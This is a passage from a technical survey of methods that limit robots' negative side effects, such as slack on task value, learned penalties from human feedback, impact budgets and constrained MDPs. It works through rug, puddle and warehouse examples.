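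They solve each constrained problem by linear programming, which optimises a weighted sum of variables under linear constraints. The variables are not the actions themselves but the numbers x(s, a), each of which is the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. With discounting, later occasions count for less. Task value and impact are both sums over these numbers, so the side-effect problem becomes

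minimise Σ x(s, a) d(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V* − δ,

where r and d are the task reward and the impact of each action. Further constraints make the numbers consistent with the transition probabilities: apart from the start, the agent can leave a state only as often as it has entered it. The solution gives a policy directly. If x is 6 for one action in a state and 2 for another, the agent takes the first with probability 3/4.

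This method allows the 2-point detour at any slack of 2 or more. However, it generally returns a randomised policy. Pineda and colleagues proved that finding the best policy without randomisation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large problems. Miura and colleagues note that a policy without randomisation can still be useful when people need to interpret it.

The change also weakens one part of the original guarantee. The constraint applies only to the value from the starting state, which a large loss in an unlikely situation barely lowers. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the robot finds the doorway partly blocked. Abandoning the 100-point task in that situation loses only 1 point on average, which is well within a slack of 10. Under local action restriction, the robot could lose at most 10 points from that situation onwards.

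An agent can also exceed its slack if it makes a new plan partway through. If the slack is 10 points and the agent measures it afresh from the current state, it can give up 10 points of task performance before the new plan and another 10 after it. To stay within the original limit, it has to keep track of how much it has already given up.

### Optimal policies in larger problems

Linear programming has to consider every state, including those no sensible policy would visit. Miura and colleagues combine the constrained formulation with heuristic search, which starts from the initial state and adds new states only as promising policies reach them. Estimates of the remaining cost guide the search, and if they never exceed the true cost, the method still finds an optimal policy.

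They work with stochastic shortest path problems, in which the agent incurs an undiscounted cost at each step until it reaches a goal. They assume that at least one policy is certain to reach the goal and that any policy that might never reach it has an infinite task cost. Under these assumptions, they prove that some optimal policy within the slack is certain to reach the goal. The second assumption applies only to the task cost, so the side-effect cost can be zero in most states, as with a penalty for hitting a particular object.

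This result affects whether slack can lead to inaction. In the rug example, doing nothing loses 100 points, so a slack of 100 allows it. If the designer instead deducts points for every minute until the robot delivers the box, never delivering it loses infinitely many points, so no finite slack allows the robot to do nothing forever.

Miura and colleagues compared their optimal policies with those from an older algorithm, lexicographic value iteration. In a search-and-rescue problem on a grid, the first objective was to save a survivor quickly and the second was to save fuel. As they varied the per-step limit, the older algorithm's results jumped from one balance of time and fuel to another. The optimal randomised policies changed more gradually as the slack grew. The differences were less clear on three simulated racetracks, where the objectives were finishing time, changes of speed and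 entry into unsafe places. On one track, the older algorithm failed to give up any time for the other two objectives, but its results on those two were not significantly different from those of the optimal policies. On the other two tracks, both methods achieved similar values, although the older algorithm's values fluctuated more.

Heuristic search saved more computation when it could ignore more of the problem. On a racetrack with 74,636 states and slacks of 0.1, linear programming took 362 seconds, while the basic heuristic search generated 3,766 states and took 23 seconds. In the larger rescue problems, which had tens of millions of states, linear programming solved none within the limits of an hour and 2 gigabytes of memory, while the heuristic methods solved between 17 and 28 of the 30 instances in each group. But on a racetrack where the search had to explore more than half of the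 states, it was often no faster than linear programming and sometimes slower.

### What a slack guarantees

If the model of the task is correct and the planning is exact, the agent's expected task loss is at most δ. An error in the estimate of V* shifts this limit by the same amount, so if the planner's estimate is 3 points too low, the agent may lose δ + 3. The guarantee also applies only to the reward as written, so it is only as good as the optimum from which the designer measures the slack.

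The problem always has a solution, because the best policy for the task is within any slack. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage over fixed constraints, which may be impossible to satisfy. Raising the slack can't increase the lowest achievable impact, since every policy within the smaller slack is also within the larger one.

That second property applies to a single measure of side effects. If the designer ranks two kinds of side effect below the task, more slack on the task can make the lower-ranked kind worse. Miura and colleagues explain that the extra slack may allow a better result on the second objective, which then constrains the third more tightly. For example, a robot with more time might find a route that avoids the rug entirely but passes close to a vase. With less time, it would have dirtied the rug somewhat but kept the vase safe.

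The solution may also waste task value if two policies have equally low impact. Suppose the robot could take a slower detour worth 70 points, also with an impact of 2. At a slack of 50, the rule lets the agent choose either this detour or the 85-point one. The designer can fix this by having the agent choose the policy with the higher task value when impacts are equal, which makes the result Pareto-optimal.

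This method sets no ceiling on side effects. If avoiding some damage would lower task performance by more than δ, the agent causes the damage, however severe. When the robot discovers the plan that earns 1,000 points and wrecks the room with an impact of 100, V* rises from 100 to 1,000. A slack of 15, which previously allowed the detour, now requires at least 985 points, and wrecking the room is the only plan that qualifies. The robot would take the detour only with a slack of at least 915. It would also take the detour under a penalty weight of 10, because the extra 915 points from wrecking the room are less than the 980-point penalty for the extra 98 units of impact.

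### Choosing the slack

Miura and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes that people can state an allowable deviation from the optimum more easily than a fixed limit on cost. This is often plausible, since someone who has never thought about how heavily to penalise a dirty rug may well know how many extra minutes a delivery can take. Wray and colleagues' 10-second allowance for drivers is one example of such a deviation.

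But a delay that the designer can tolerate may not be a good trade-off against side effects. At a slack of 14 the robot cuts the corner of the rug, and at 15 it avoids the rug altogether. A designer who chose 14 without seeing the plans would not know that one more point of slack would reduce the impact from 8 to 2.

A slack can also be too large. Suppose another plan is worth 20 points and has an impact of 1.9. At a slack of 80, the robot chooses it over the detour, giving up 65 points to reduce impact by 0.1. Within the slack, any reduction in side effects outweighs any loss of task value, which reverses the strict order. The designer should therefore assume that the agent will give up as much as δ in task value for any reduction in side effects, however small.

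One remedy is to compute the best policy for several slacks and let the user compare the results. Miura and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which the planner shows the user every Pareto-optimal policy, but they caution that a very large set may be hard to present. Saisubramanian and colleagues instead use an algorithm to estimate the slack needed to avoid the side effects.

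## Planning experiments with slack on negative side effects

In *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (2020), Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein outlined a way to combine slack with a penalty that the agent learns after deployment. They described the method more fully in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) and extended it in their 2022 article on side effects in the open world.

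In this setting, the robot is already in service when somebody notices the harm. Rewriting its reward function could fix the problem but can also damage behaviour that already works. For example, engineers have tested a self-driving car's model for safe behaviour such as yielding to pedestrians. If they changed the reward, they would probably have to take the car off the road while they tested it again. Adding a second reward function for side effects leaves the original unchanged.

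Saisubramanian and colleagues give three reasons for ranking the two rewards instead of adding them together. First, the task takes priority in the settings they consider. Second, the two rewards may have different units. Third, weights take effort to tune and may not guarantee anything about task performance.

### Assumptions and procedure

The method assumes that the robot's model of its task is correct, so the best policy in the model is also the best for the task in the real world. The robot starts with no information about side effects, but its description of each state must contain features that predict them. For example, a robot whose state description distinguishes rugs from bare floor can learn to keep off rugs in general, while one that records only its position must learn about each place separately.

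The side effects must be undesirable but not safety-critical, and they must not prevent the robot from finishing its task. In the feedback experiments, they also occur immediately and recur every time the robot takes the same action in the same state, so the penalty for a run must be the sum of the penalties for its actions. This excludes cases such as a floor that can bear two heavy loads but cracks under the third, because no trip causes a fixed share of the damage.

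The procedure has three steps:

1. The robot collects information about harmful actions, either from a person or by exploring.
2. A statistical model learns from this information and predicts a penalty for every action in every state.
3. The robot plans again, minimising the predicted penalty within the slack on its task.

### Estimating the slack

The designer can set the slack from the user's tolerance for delay, but Saisubramanian and colleagues also give an algorithm that calculates the smallest slack needed to avoid side effects altogether. It solves the task once with every action available, which gives V\*. It then disables every action that causes a side effect and solves the task again, which gives a value V̂. The estimate is

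δ = | V\* − V̂ |.

If the robot can no longer complete the task once the harmful actions are gone, the algorithm returns infinity.

In the rug example, V\* is 100. Disabling every push over the rug removes the straight and corner routes, leaving the detour, worth 85, as the best plan. The estimate is therefore 15, the slack at which the robot switches to the detour. If the rug filled the only doorway, the estimate would be infinite.

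The same calculation works for the driving problem in their experiments, where a move costs 1 at high speed and 2 at low speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashes water, with a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian is nearby and 5 otherwise. Suppose a street takes 20 moves, has no side roads, and has three puddles, one of them next to a pedestrian. Without discounting, the fastest trip costs 20. If the car may not speed through puddles, the cheapest trip costs 23, so the estimated slack is 3. With less slack, the car slows down first where the penalty is highest:

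| Slack | Puddles crossed slowly | Travel cost | Side-effect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | The one by the pedestrian | 21 | 10 |
| 2 | That one and one other | 22 | 5 |
| 3 | All three | 23 | 0 |

If a side road avoided all three puddles for two extra moves, the estimate would fall to 2.

Saisubramanian and colleagues prove that the estimate is the minimum slack needed, provided that side effects are avoidable, the algorithm knows which actions cause them, and the planner solves both problems exactly. If the algorithm misses a harmful action, V̂ may be too high and the slack too small. If it disables a harmless action by mistake, the slack may be too large, or infinite when every route depends on that action.

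The estimate also doesn't account for how much slack each reduction in side effects requires. In an example from Saisubramanian and colleagues, avoiding all side effects requires a slack of 50% of the optimal value, while a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of only three. Many users would prefer the smaller slack, but the algorithm returns the larger one. The designer has to choose the slack when side effects are unavoidable or when the estimate is more than the user will tolerate.

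The LMDP's per-step limit, η = (1 − γ)δ, can forbid a single loss well within the slack, as it did with the 2-point detour. Saisubramanian and colleagues repeat this limit in their account of the method. If the planner uses it with an estimated slack above zero, it rules out every policy that finishes the task without side effects. The per-step losses can add up to δ only over infinitely many steps, so a policy that obeys the limit and finishes the task loses less than δ. But every policy without side effects loses at least δ, by the algorithm's definition of δ. The agents in the experiments still reduced side effects with slacks estimated this way, so the planner presumably applied the slack less strictly than the formula implies.

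### What each kind of feedback teaches

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several ways for a person to tell the robot about side effects. Only one gives the exact penalty. With the others, the robot records a penalty of 0 for acceptable actions and a fixed penalty for unacceptable ones, which the researchers set to the maximum of 10 in their experiments.

| Feedback | What the person does | What the robot records |
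|---|---|---|
| Random queries | Gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | That penalty |
| Strict approval | Rejects every randomly chosen action that causes a side effect | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved |
| Lenient approval | Rejects only actions with severe side effects | 10 if rejected, 0 if approved |
| Corrections | Watches the robot, stops it at a harmful action and names a better one | 10 for every other action in that state |
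| Demonstrations | Performs the whole task acceptably | 10 wherever the robot's own policy differs |

Strict approval treats mild and severe side effects alike, which can mislead the robot when it can't avoid both. Suppose it has to push the box over either two squares with a penalty of 10 each or three squares with a penalty of 5 each. The true totals are 20 and 15, so the second route is better. Under strict approval, the robot would estimate the totals as 20 and 30 and take the first route. Under lenient approval, it would estimate them as 20 and 0 and choose correctly here, but it would also drive over mildly harmful squares that it could easily have avoided.

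Demonstrations lead the robot to label some harmless actions as harmful. If two routes are equally harmless and the person shows one, a robot that had planned to take the other concludes that its own route is harmful. It also learns nothing about states the person never visited. Corrections have a similar bias, because the robot treats every action except the recommended one as harmful, even if several would have been fine.

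The robot can also learn without a person by exploring, preferably in a simulator. The experiments compared three strategies, in which the robot tried a random action with a probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and otherwise followed its original policy. The three strategies performed similarly, and even at 0.9 the robot seems to have stayed mostly near its original route. Exploring that region was often enough, because the states on and near the route matter most for the task.

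### Box-pushing and driving experiments

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on five box-pushing problems and five driving problems, each on a grid of 15 by 15 squares. Every action in the box-pushing problems took one unit of time. Pushing the box had a penalty of 10 on one kind of surface, 5 on another, and none on the rest. The results are averages over 100 trials of planning and execution, with γ at 0.95.

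The learning problem was small. In box-pushing, the statistical model's only inputs were whether the robot was pushing the box and which of three surfaces was under it, which allows six combinations. In driving, the inputs were the speed and whether there was a puddle or a pedestrian, which allows at most eight. Good results here are weak evidence about harms whose warning signs are harder to describe.

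An oracle agent with perfect knowledge of the side effects showed the lowest achievable penalty, and an agent that never asked for feedback showed what happened without learning. When side effects were avoidable, 500 random queries or 500 strict approvals were enough to reduce them significantly. Corrections needed fewer samples, but a person had to watch the robot constantly. Lenient approval did worse because it never taught the robot about mild side effects. Demonstrations were better than no feedback, but adding more did not always help. Some demonstrated behaviour also reduced task performance by more than the slack allowed, so the robot could not adopt it.

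*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* tests the effect of slack by varying it from 40% to 100% of the estimate, using 7,000 queries for human feedback and 100 episodes for exploration. As the slack grew, the side-effect penalty tended to fall while the cost of the task changed little. With some kinds of feedback, performance was the same at every slack. More slack only widens the choice of policies, so it can't help a robot that misjudges which ones are harmful.

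In some box-pushing problems, every path to the goal crossed a harmful surface. The estimated slack was then infinite, so the experiments used 15% of the expected task cost instead. Estimates for avoidable side effects had typically been within that limit. Most kinds of feedback still worked about as well as before. Strict approval did worse, for the reason given above, while demonstrations now matched the other methods.

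The 2020 and 2022 papers differ on whether the driving problems included unavoidable side effects. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) mentions similar results for driving, but the 2022 article omits them and says that the car can always avoid splashing by slowing down. The evidence for unavoidable side effects therefore comes only from box-pushing.

The 15% figure also depends on these particular grids. In the street example, a fourth puddle would raise the estimate from 15% to 20% of the fastest trip.

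### The comparison with a weighted penalty

One agent in the experiments used a penalty weight, in a method adapted from Krakovna and colleagues. It maximised r − βd, where r was the reward, β was the penalty weight and d was the deviation from what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The researchers calculated d from a model of side effects learned through random queries. They tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported results for 0.8, which had given the best trade-off in training.

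This agent performed poorly no matter how many queries its learned model of side effects was trained on. With a perfect model, it did much better and sometimes came close to the oracle. So a weighted penalty could produce good policies in these problems, and its poor results depended heavily on errors in the learned model.

The street example suggests why such errors might hurt a weighted penalty more than a slack. Suppose that d is simply the penalty of 5 or 10. Slowing down means a loss of 1, so with β at 0.8 the car slows for every puddle, just as it does with a slack of 3. Now suppose that the learned model underestimates every penalty by a factor of five, so that it predicts 1 and 2. For the weighted agent, slowing at an ordinary puddle still means a loss of 1 but now gains only 0.8, so it drives through at full speed. An agent with a slack of 3 still slows for all three puddles, because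 shrinking every penalty by the same factor doesn't change which policy has the lowest total. The slack has this advantage only for errors of scale, since neither agent would slow down for a puddle that the model missed.

The tested weights may also have been too low. Saisubramanian and colleagues kept β below 1 because the task has priority, but whether a weight of 0.8 gives the task priority depends on the units of d. If d equals the penalty, a severe side effect counts as much as eight moves. If d runs from 0 to 1, as relative reachability does, the same side effect counts as less than one move, and no weight up to 0.9 would make the car slow down.

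The two agents also differed in that the slack agent used an estimate fitted to each problem, while the weighted agent used a single weight throughout. The researchers say a direct comparison was not feasible because the original penalty method rests on assumptions that did not hold in their setting. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of using a slack instead of a weight. A cleaner test would give both agents the same predictions of harm and compare their side effects at the same level of task performance.

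### When replanning is not enough

Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated the experiments without the features that predict side effects, which were surface type for the box-pushing robot and puddles and pedestrians for the car. Both then had trouble avoiding side effects. The feedback had become contradictory because the same push was harmful in one place and harmless in another, and the robot could not tell the two apart. Giving every push the same average penalty would encourage the robot to push the box a shorter distance, but not to go round the rug.

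Replanning also achieves little when side effects are unavoidable, for instance when a rug covers the whole floor. For such cases Saisubramanian and colleagues propose environment shaping, in which a person changes the surroundings instead of the robot's reward. The robot shows a few sample runs of its best policy. The person works out how much harm that policy causes and chooses the change with the highest utility, where

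utility = reduction in side-effect penalty − cost of the change.

Suppose the straight route over the rug has a penalty of 10. Removing the rug has a cost of 3 and eliminates the penalty, so its utility is 7. Covering the rug with a sheet has a cost of 1 but leaves a penalty of 4, so its utility is 5. The person therefore tries removing the rug first. The robot plans again in the changed room, and they repeat this process until the penalty is within the person's tolerance, no untried changes remain, or no remaining change is worth its cost.

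In this method, slack instead limits how much task value the robot may lose from changes to the room, compared with its best policy in the original room. If moving a table forces the robot to take too long a detour, the person has to put the table back. The robot never learns about side effects, so it needs neither a penalty function nor features that predict them. However, the person must be able to predict the robot's behavior from a few runs and must be allowed to rearrange the room.

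### Choosing what to ask

The earlier experiments used one feedback format at a time. Anand and Saisubramanian let the robot choose which states to ask about and which format to use. Their method groups similar states and asks more questions in the groups where recent feedback disagreed most with the robot's predictions. It chooses a format based on how likely the person is to answer, how much effort the answer takes, and how well the robot has learned from that format so far. It also occasionally tries formats it has rarely used.

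The method caused about as much harm as the alternatives, or less, in four simulated environments. Combining feedback formats generally helped, but the best order varied. Demonstrations followed by corrections led to a lower penalty when the robot had to push a box around hazards, while the reverse order worked better in a room with vases. The researchers simulated the human answers, assumed those answers were accurate, and left studies with real users to future work.

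Although Saisubramanian worked on both projects, this robot does not use a slack. It adds the task reward and the learned penalty, each with a weight of 1, so nothing limits the loss of task performance. In the vase environment, where side effects were unavoidable, its average cost of reaching the goal was 63.0, which is 75% higher than the 36.0 for a robot that ignored side effects. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the penalties had a cost of 54.5, or 51% more. A slack of 15% would have limited the average cost to 41.4 and ruled out both policies. In the box-pushing environment, where side effects were avoidable, the increase was only 16%.

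### Priorities that change with context

A fixed ranking puts the task ahead of side effects everywhere. Rustagi and colleagues let the ranking depend on the robot's situation. In one of their simulated problems, an underwater robot collects chemical samples. When it is carrying samples near coral, it prioritizes avoiding damage to the coral, then delivering the samples. In strong eddies it puts saving the battery first, and elsewhere it puts delivery first.

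The algorithm calculates one policy for each context, as if that context applied everywhere, then combines them by using each policy only where its context applies. The combined policy can trap the robot in a loop. For example, a warehouse robot's shortest route might lead through a narrow corridor where people work. The robot enters the corridor because delivery has priority on the open floor. Once it is inside, not disturbing the workers has priority, so it backs out and the cycle starts again.

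The algorithm finds such loops by checking whether the robot has any chance of reaching its goal from each state. It then keeps the actions for the more important contexts fixed and replans for the least important context in the loop. If the loop remains, it also replans for the next context up, and so on. The researchers prove that this finds a policy without such loops whenever one exists.

The table shows how often each method reached the goal, averaged over 100 trials in five versions of each problem:

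| Method | Underwater | Warehouse | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMDP, solved one context at a time | 39.2% | 28.3% | 88.7% |
| Neural network with adjustable weights | 62.4% | 94.1% | 98.6% |
| Combined policies, loops not removed | 88.4% | 83.0% | 95.2% |
| Combined policies, loops removed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Loops removed, contexts learned from experts | 97.2% | 96.4% | 62.8% |

In the last row, the robot inferred which context applied in each state from ten simulated expert runs. It often got this wrong in the taxi problem, and its success rate varied widely between trials. Rustagi and colleagues also tested the methods indoors on a small wheeled robot, which reached its goal only when the algorithm had removed the loops.

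Removing the loops clearly helps, but the study doesn't show that changing rankings are better than changing weights. The simple weighted sum it tested treated every state as belonging to the most important context, so it couldn't change its priorities. The method that could adjust its weights used a neural network instead of a planner. The study also measured the trade-off by each method's worst score on any objective, which rewards balance, whereas a strict ranking will sacrifice a lower objective for any gain on a higher one.

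### Teams of robots

Several robots can cause harm together even if each would be harmless alone. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems Using Distributed Coordination* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of robots pushing boxes in adjacent rooms, where the floors make a loud noise if neighbours push at the same time. Each robot has its own task and slack, but the side-effect penalty depends on what the robots do together. The method divides this joint penalty among small groups of robots whose actions can combine to cause harm.

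Giving each robot slack does not solve the problem unless the robots coordinate. Suppose two robots are about to push at the same moment and each has enough slack to wait one minute. If both wait, they make the same noise a minute later, so one has to wait while the other pushes.

Choudhury and colleagues therefore extended Q-learning so that the robots agree on joint actions to reduce side effects while each stays within its slack. They compared these robots with robots that learned independently and with robots that each took an equal share of the group's penalty but did not communicate. The coordinated robots caused the fewest side effects at every team size tested. Their largest reduction was 90%, achieved by a team of seven that used little of its slack.

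*Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (Rustagi and Saisubramanian, 2025) avoids joint planning by dividing the penalty among the robots. The algorithm estimates each robot's share of the blame by calculating how the joint penalty would have changed if that robot's circumstances had been different. The robots with the most blame then plan again, each using its share as a penalty. With 100 robots, the basic version took about 4 minutes in an underwater problem, 12 in a warehouse and 205 in a simulated kitchen.

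The experiments use a joint penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of robots involved. In its simplest form, the penalty for n robots carrying large shelves through the same corridor is ln(n + 1). It rises from 0.69 to 1.10 when a second robot enters, but only from 2.40 to 2.48 when an eleventh does. Sending one robot away from a crowded corridor therefore barely lowers the penalty unless others leave too.

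Side effects fell considerably when only half of a team's robots replanned. Some remained even when every robot replanned, because the method puts completing the task optimally first and the robots may have no harmless way to do that. Choudhury and colleagues' slack lets each robot perform its task somewhat less than optimally to avoid side effects.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested their method on two real robots, on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. Robots that ignored side effects encountered them in 40.3% of states, and the best version of blame assignment reduced this to 10.3%. A rival method, which weighs a robot's own reward against its effect on others, did worse than ignoring side effects, at 46.8%. The researchers attribute this to the joint penalty being smaller with fewer robots, which makes each robot less cautious. If they are right, a penalty weight that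 suits a large team may be too low for a small one.

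## Capping total impact with a budget

With an impact budget, the designer fixes the most impact the robot may have, and the robot does the task as well as it can within that limit. Neither a penalty weight nor a slack sets such a limit. In the rug example, if a plan that wrecks the room has a high enough reward, the robot will follow it under either rule.

### From a "budget" to a unit of impact

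Amodei and colleagues mention the budget in a single clause, as an alternative to giving the agent a preference for low-impact methods. They thought the main difficulty was defining "change to the environment" and did not discuss the budget's size or unit. The unit makes a budget hard to set, because hardly anyone knows how much change five units of relative reachability represents, whereas most people can say how many extra minutes a delivery may take.

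In Turner's early version of AUP, one unit of impact is the AUP penalty for using a reference device that spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The designer gives the agent a budget of N units. The agent recalculates the unit at every step and keeps the smallest nonzero value so far. If the agent expects an action to enlarge the unit, the penalty for that action is greater than any reward it could get from the whole task.

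Formally, this is still a weighted penalty. The task reward u lies between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises

u − (total penalty) / (N × unit).

Doing nothing has no penalty, so it scores at least zero. A plan whose penalty exceeds N units loses more than 1 and scores below zero, so the agent never chooses it. The weight therefore caps the penalty at N units.

This cap is much stricter than its nominal value. If we divide the task values in the rug example by 100, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and write B for the allowance N × unit, the detour scores 0.85 − 2/B. This score is positive only when B is above 2.35, even though the detour's impact is only 2. The robot switches to the straight route, which has an impact of 10, only when B is above 53, so with an allowance of 50 it still takes the detour and uses only 2.

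Turner advised starting with a small budget N and raising it slowly until the agent is useful. Nobody knows which new plans one more unit will allow until they try it, so the procedure is safe only if catastrophic plans have far more impact than useful ones.

### The constrained MDP

A designer can also impose the cap directly, by means of a constrained MDP (CMDP). Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023), in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, give the standard form, which allows several costs, each with its own limit. With impact as the only cost, the problem is to maximise V(π) subject to

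D(π) = E[ d₀ + γd₁ + γ²d₂ + … ] ≤ b,

where d₀, d₁ and so on are the impacts at successive steps. Low and colleagues point out that this form assumes two things. The designer must know the cost function, and the total cost must be a sum of costs for single steps.

Linear programming solves the problem with the same counts x(s, a) as for a slack, but the reward and the impact trade places:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

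subject to Σ x(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ b

and, for every state s′, Σₐ x(s′, a) = start(s′) + γ Σ x(s, a) T(s, a, s′).

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and start(s′) is 1 for the starting state and 0 for the others. The last line is a balance equation that keeps the counts consistent.

With a single budget, the best policy needs to choose at random in at most one state, and only between two actions. With n states, the program has n balance equations and one budget constraint, so if it has an optimal solution, it has one with at most n + 1 nonzero variables. An agent that visits all n states needs at least one nonzero variable for each, which leaves at most one more for a second action in one of the states. The same reasoning applies if it visits fewer states.

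### The four plans under a budget

If the robot has to commit to one plan, the budget gives these results:

| Budget b | Plans within the budget | Choice | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 2 to just under 8 | Nothing, Detour | Detour | 85 |
| 8 to just under 10 | Nothing, Detour, Corner | Corner | 94 |
| 10 or more | All four | Straight | 100 |

A budget can select Corner, as a slack can. It can select any Pareto-optimal plan if the designer sets b to that plan's impact. No plan within that budget has a higher task value, because it would also have no more impact, and the selected plan would then not be Pareto-optimal.

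The range of budgets that selects a plan depends only on impact. In the earlier variant without the corner plan, hardly any penalty weight selected the detour, whose impact was 8.4 or 8.5. Any budget from 8.5 to just under 10 selects the detour in both cases, so a designer who raises the budget from zero in steps of 1 finds it at 9.

Suppose again that the robot finds the plan that earns 1,000 points and wrecks the room, with an impact of 100. With a budget of 5, it still takes the detour, however large the reward for wrecking the room.

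However, the budget sets no minimum for task performance. At b = 1.9 the robot leaves the box where it is, although a budget of 2.0 would let it earn 85 points. The designer therefore needs a rough idea of how much impact the task requires.

### Average impact and the impact of each run

The CMDP limits expected impact, so a robot that is allowed to choose between plans at random can exceed the budget in some runs if it stays far enough below it in others. With b = 8, the best policy is the mixture that beat Corner earlier, in which the robot goes straight 75% of the time and takes the detour otherwise. This gives an average task value of 96.25 and an average impact of 8, but the impact is 10 whenever the robot goes straight.

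How much this matters depends on who bears the impact. If one warehouse receives 1,000 deliveries, their total impact will be close to 8,000, and the owner may care only about that total. But if the deliveries go to 1,000 different households, the robot exceeds the limit in about 750 homes.

A cap on the average also allows rare disasters. If the plan that wrecks the room is available, the best policy with b = 8 takes the detour in about 94% of runs and wrecks the room in the other 6%. Its average impact is exactly 8, and its average task value is 141.

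A cap of b on the average impact guarantees only that the chance of an impact of k times b or more is at most 1/k. To use this guarantee to keep the chance of an impact of 100 to at most 1%, the designer would have to set b to 1. With that budget, the robot takes the detour in half its runs and does nothing in the rest.

A per-run cap requires every run to stay within b. A chance constraint is less strict and lets a small fraction of runs exceed b. For the original four plans with b = 8, the three kinds of limit compare as follows:

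| Limit | Best policy | Average task value | Runs with impact above 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average impact at most 8 | Straight 75%, Detour 25% | 96.25 | 75% |
| At most 10% of runs above 8 | Corner 90%, Straight 10% | 94.6 | 10% |
| No run above 8 | Corner | 94 | None |

Keeping every run within the budget is easy here because each plan has a definite impact. It is harder when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the wheels slip onto the rug in 1% of detours and 5% of trips across the corner, and each slip raises the impact to 10. No plan that moves the box can then keep every run below 8, so a per-run cap makes the robot do nothing. A chance constraint that lets 1% of runs exceed the cap allows the detour, whose average impact rises only from 2 to 2.08.

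A chance constraint restricts how often runs may exceed the impact limit, but not by how much. If the robot can wreck the room and 10% of runs may exceed the limit, it will wreck the room in the full 10%. The average impact is then 17.2, more than twice what the cap on the average allowed. A designer who worries about both frequency and severity needs a limit on each.

Planning is also harder with a per-run cap. The agent has to track how much of the budget it has used, so each state in the planning problem must include the remaining budget. With 1,000 states and 100 possible levels of remaining budget, the planner has to consider 100,000 combinations. A cap on the average doesn't require this tracking, because the linear program determines in advance how often the agent takes each action.

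Some experimental evidence on this difference comes from *Green SARC* (Besanson, 2026), which studies AI agents that call tools and other agents under budgets for tokens (the units of text for which model providers charge) and carbon. A penalty tuned to meet the budget on average exceeded it on 91.5% of random seeds, while a gate that checked every proposed action against the remaining budget exceeded it on none.

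The gate has to predict each action's impact before the agent acts. It adds a safety margin to the forecast and allows the action only if the sum fits within the budget. A margin based on normally distributed errors covered the actual impact in 92% of real cases instead of the intended 95%, while one calibrated on past errors covered 95.2%. Even at a true error rate of 5% per action, Besanson's theorem allows an average of up to five breaches in 100 actions.

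Impact would be harder to control with a budget than token use. An agent can count its tokens exactly after each call and correct its forecasts, but it can only estimate its impact, even after acting.

### A budget of zero

A budget of zero has the same effect whether it caps the average impact or the impact of each run. Impact is never negative, so if the average is zero, the chance of any impact is zero too. But if the measure counts every change, the robot can only stand still.

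Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, make a zero budget workable by exempting some changes. They describe the world by features, such as the robot's position, whether a door is open and whether a carpet is clean. The robot may change free features but not locked ones. It does not yet know whether it may change the unknown features, so it treats them as locked. In the rug example, if the box's position is a free feature, the robot can take the detour without using any budget.

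In the linear program, this rule sets x(s, a) to zero for every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its initial value. That forbids even temporary changes, such as opening a door and then closing it. Zhang and colleagues suggest a further category for features that only have to return to their initial values by the end.

A robot that treats everything unknown as locked may do its task badly, so it can ask its user for permission. In the main example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route dirties a carpet, and the alternatives require the robot to open a door and perhaps move one of two boxes.

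The robot first finds which features are worth asking about. It plans as if it were free to change every feature it is unsure about, and notes which features the best policy changes. It then locks some of those and plans again, repeating this until no new features turn up. Here only the carpet, one door and two boxes matter. These four features can be locked in 16 combinations, but the robot has to plan for only five of them.

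If the robot may interrupt the user only once, and can ask about only a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the task value it misses by not having asked a better question. Suppose the robot has a safe route worth 60 points, and could earn 100 by crossing a carpet or 85 by opening a door. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is locked and the door is free, so it earns 60 instead of 85 and misses 25 points. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the door is locked and the carpet is free, so it misses 40 points. It should therefore ask about the carpet.

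In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) consider a robot that starts with no known safe way to do its task, because every route changes something locked or unknown. They require the robot to reach its goal, since otherwise it could keep everything unchanged by standing still. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or knows that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user it can't do the task safely.

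The best order of questions depends on which of these outcomes is likely. In one of their examples, two routes change one shared feature, and each also changes a feature of its own. Suppose the shared feature has a 50% chance of being free and the other two have a 60% chance each. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, because one refusal rules out both routes. Asking first about the features most likely to be free takes 2.24.

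If the chances are 90% for the shared feature and 10% for each of the others, both routes are probably closed. Asking about the shared feature first then takes 2.71 questions on average, while asking about the other two first takes 2.09.

The researchers propose two rules of thumb that work towards both outcomes at once. On small grids with 10 to 14 carpets, both came close to the lowest possible number of questions. With 14 carpets, calculating the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question, and the two rules were much faster.

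A zero budget can be impossible to meet when actions can go wrong. If every route carries even a small chance that the robot will slip onto a carpet, no route satisfies the constraint. Zhang and colleagues note that the designer can then replace the zero with an upper limit on how often the robot visits unsafe states, which makes the ban an ordinary budget.

### When no policy fits

If the designer measures impact relative to inaction and demands nothing else, some policy always fits the budget, because the robot can choose to do nothing. There may be no such policy if the designer also requires a minimum level of task performance, or if the baseline is something other than inaction. For example, if the budget is 2 and the robot has to earn at least 90 points with a single plan, only Straight and Corner earn enough, and both far exceed the budget.

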